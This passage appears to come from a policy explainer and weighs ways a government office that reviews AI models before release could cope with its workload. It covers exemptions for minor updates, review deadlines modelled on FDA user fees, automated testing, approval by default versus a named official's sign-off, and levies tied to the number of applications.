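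Exempting minor updates would save the most reviewer time. If officials spent 40 hours screening each of the 50 updates and found that none needed a full review, the office in the worked example would need ten reviewers instead of 48. Developers might describe major changes as minor, so the office could fully review a random sample of exempted updates and withdraw the exemption from any developer whose descriptions proved false.

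A time limit makes the office set priorities but doesn't give it more reviewer hours. With 120 applications and 48 reviewers, the office would have to cut each model's review from 1,200 hours to 600 to meet the limit. In 1992, Congress began letting the US Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for accepting target dates. Approval times fell by roughly half over the following decade. If the agency misses a target date, the drug stays off the market rather than being approved by default.

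Automated testing helps with some tasks more than others. Software can run thousands of test questions overnight, and the UK institute has released a tool that stops a test once its result is stable enough. But IFP points out that evaluators still have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. If automation halved the work per application, 48 reviewers could handle the doubled workload of 120 applications, unless developers used the same technology to double the number of versions they release again.

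Approval by default, as in the federal testing gate that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, prevents a slow office from stopping the industry. But developers could exploit the rule by filing many applications at once. It would also work worst for the most complicated models, which take longest to review and may be the most dangerous.

A safer version would apply the default only to updates that had passed the screening. If the deadline for a new model was missed, the case could go to a named senior official, who would have to sign either a release or one extension of fixed length, with published reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want a named person on every important decision, because it is harder to blame an accident on the system when someone signed for the decision.

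Congress could also link the budget to the number of applications. If each review takes 1,200 hours, every extra application needs 0.8 of a reviewer, or about $280,000 a year at IFP's rate. If the law raised the industry levy by that amount for each application above 60, the office could start recruiting when applications rose, without waiting for the next budget. Hiring would still take months, so the formula should use the number of models that developers expect to submit the following year.
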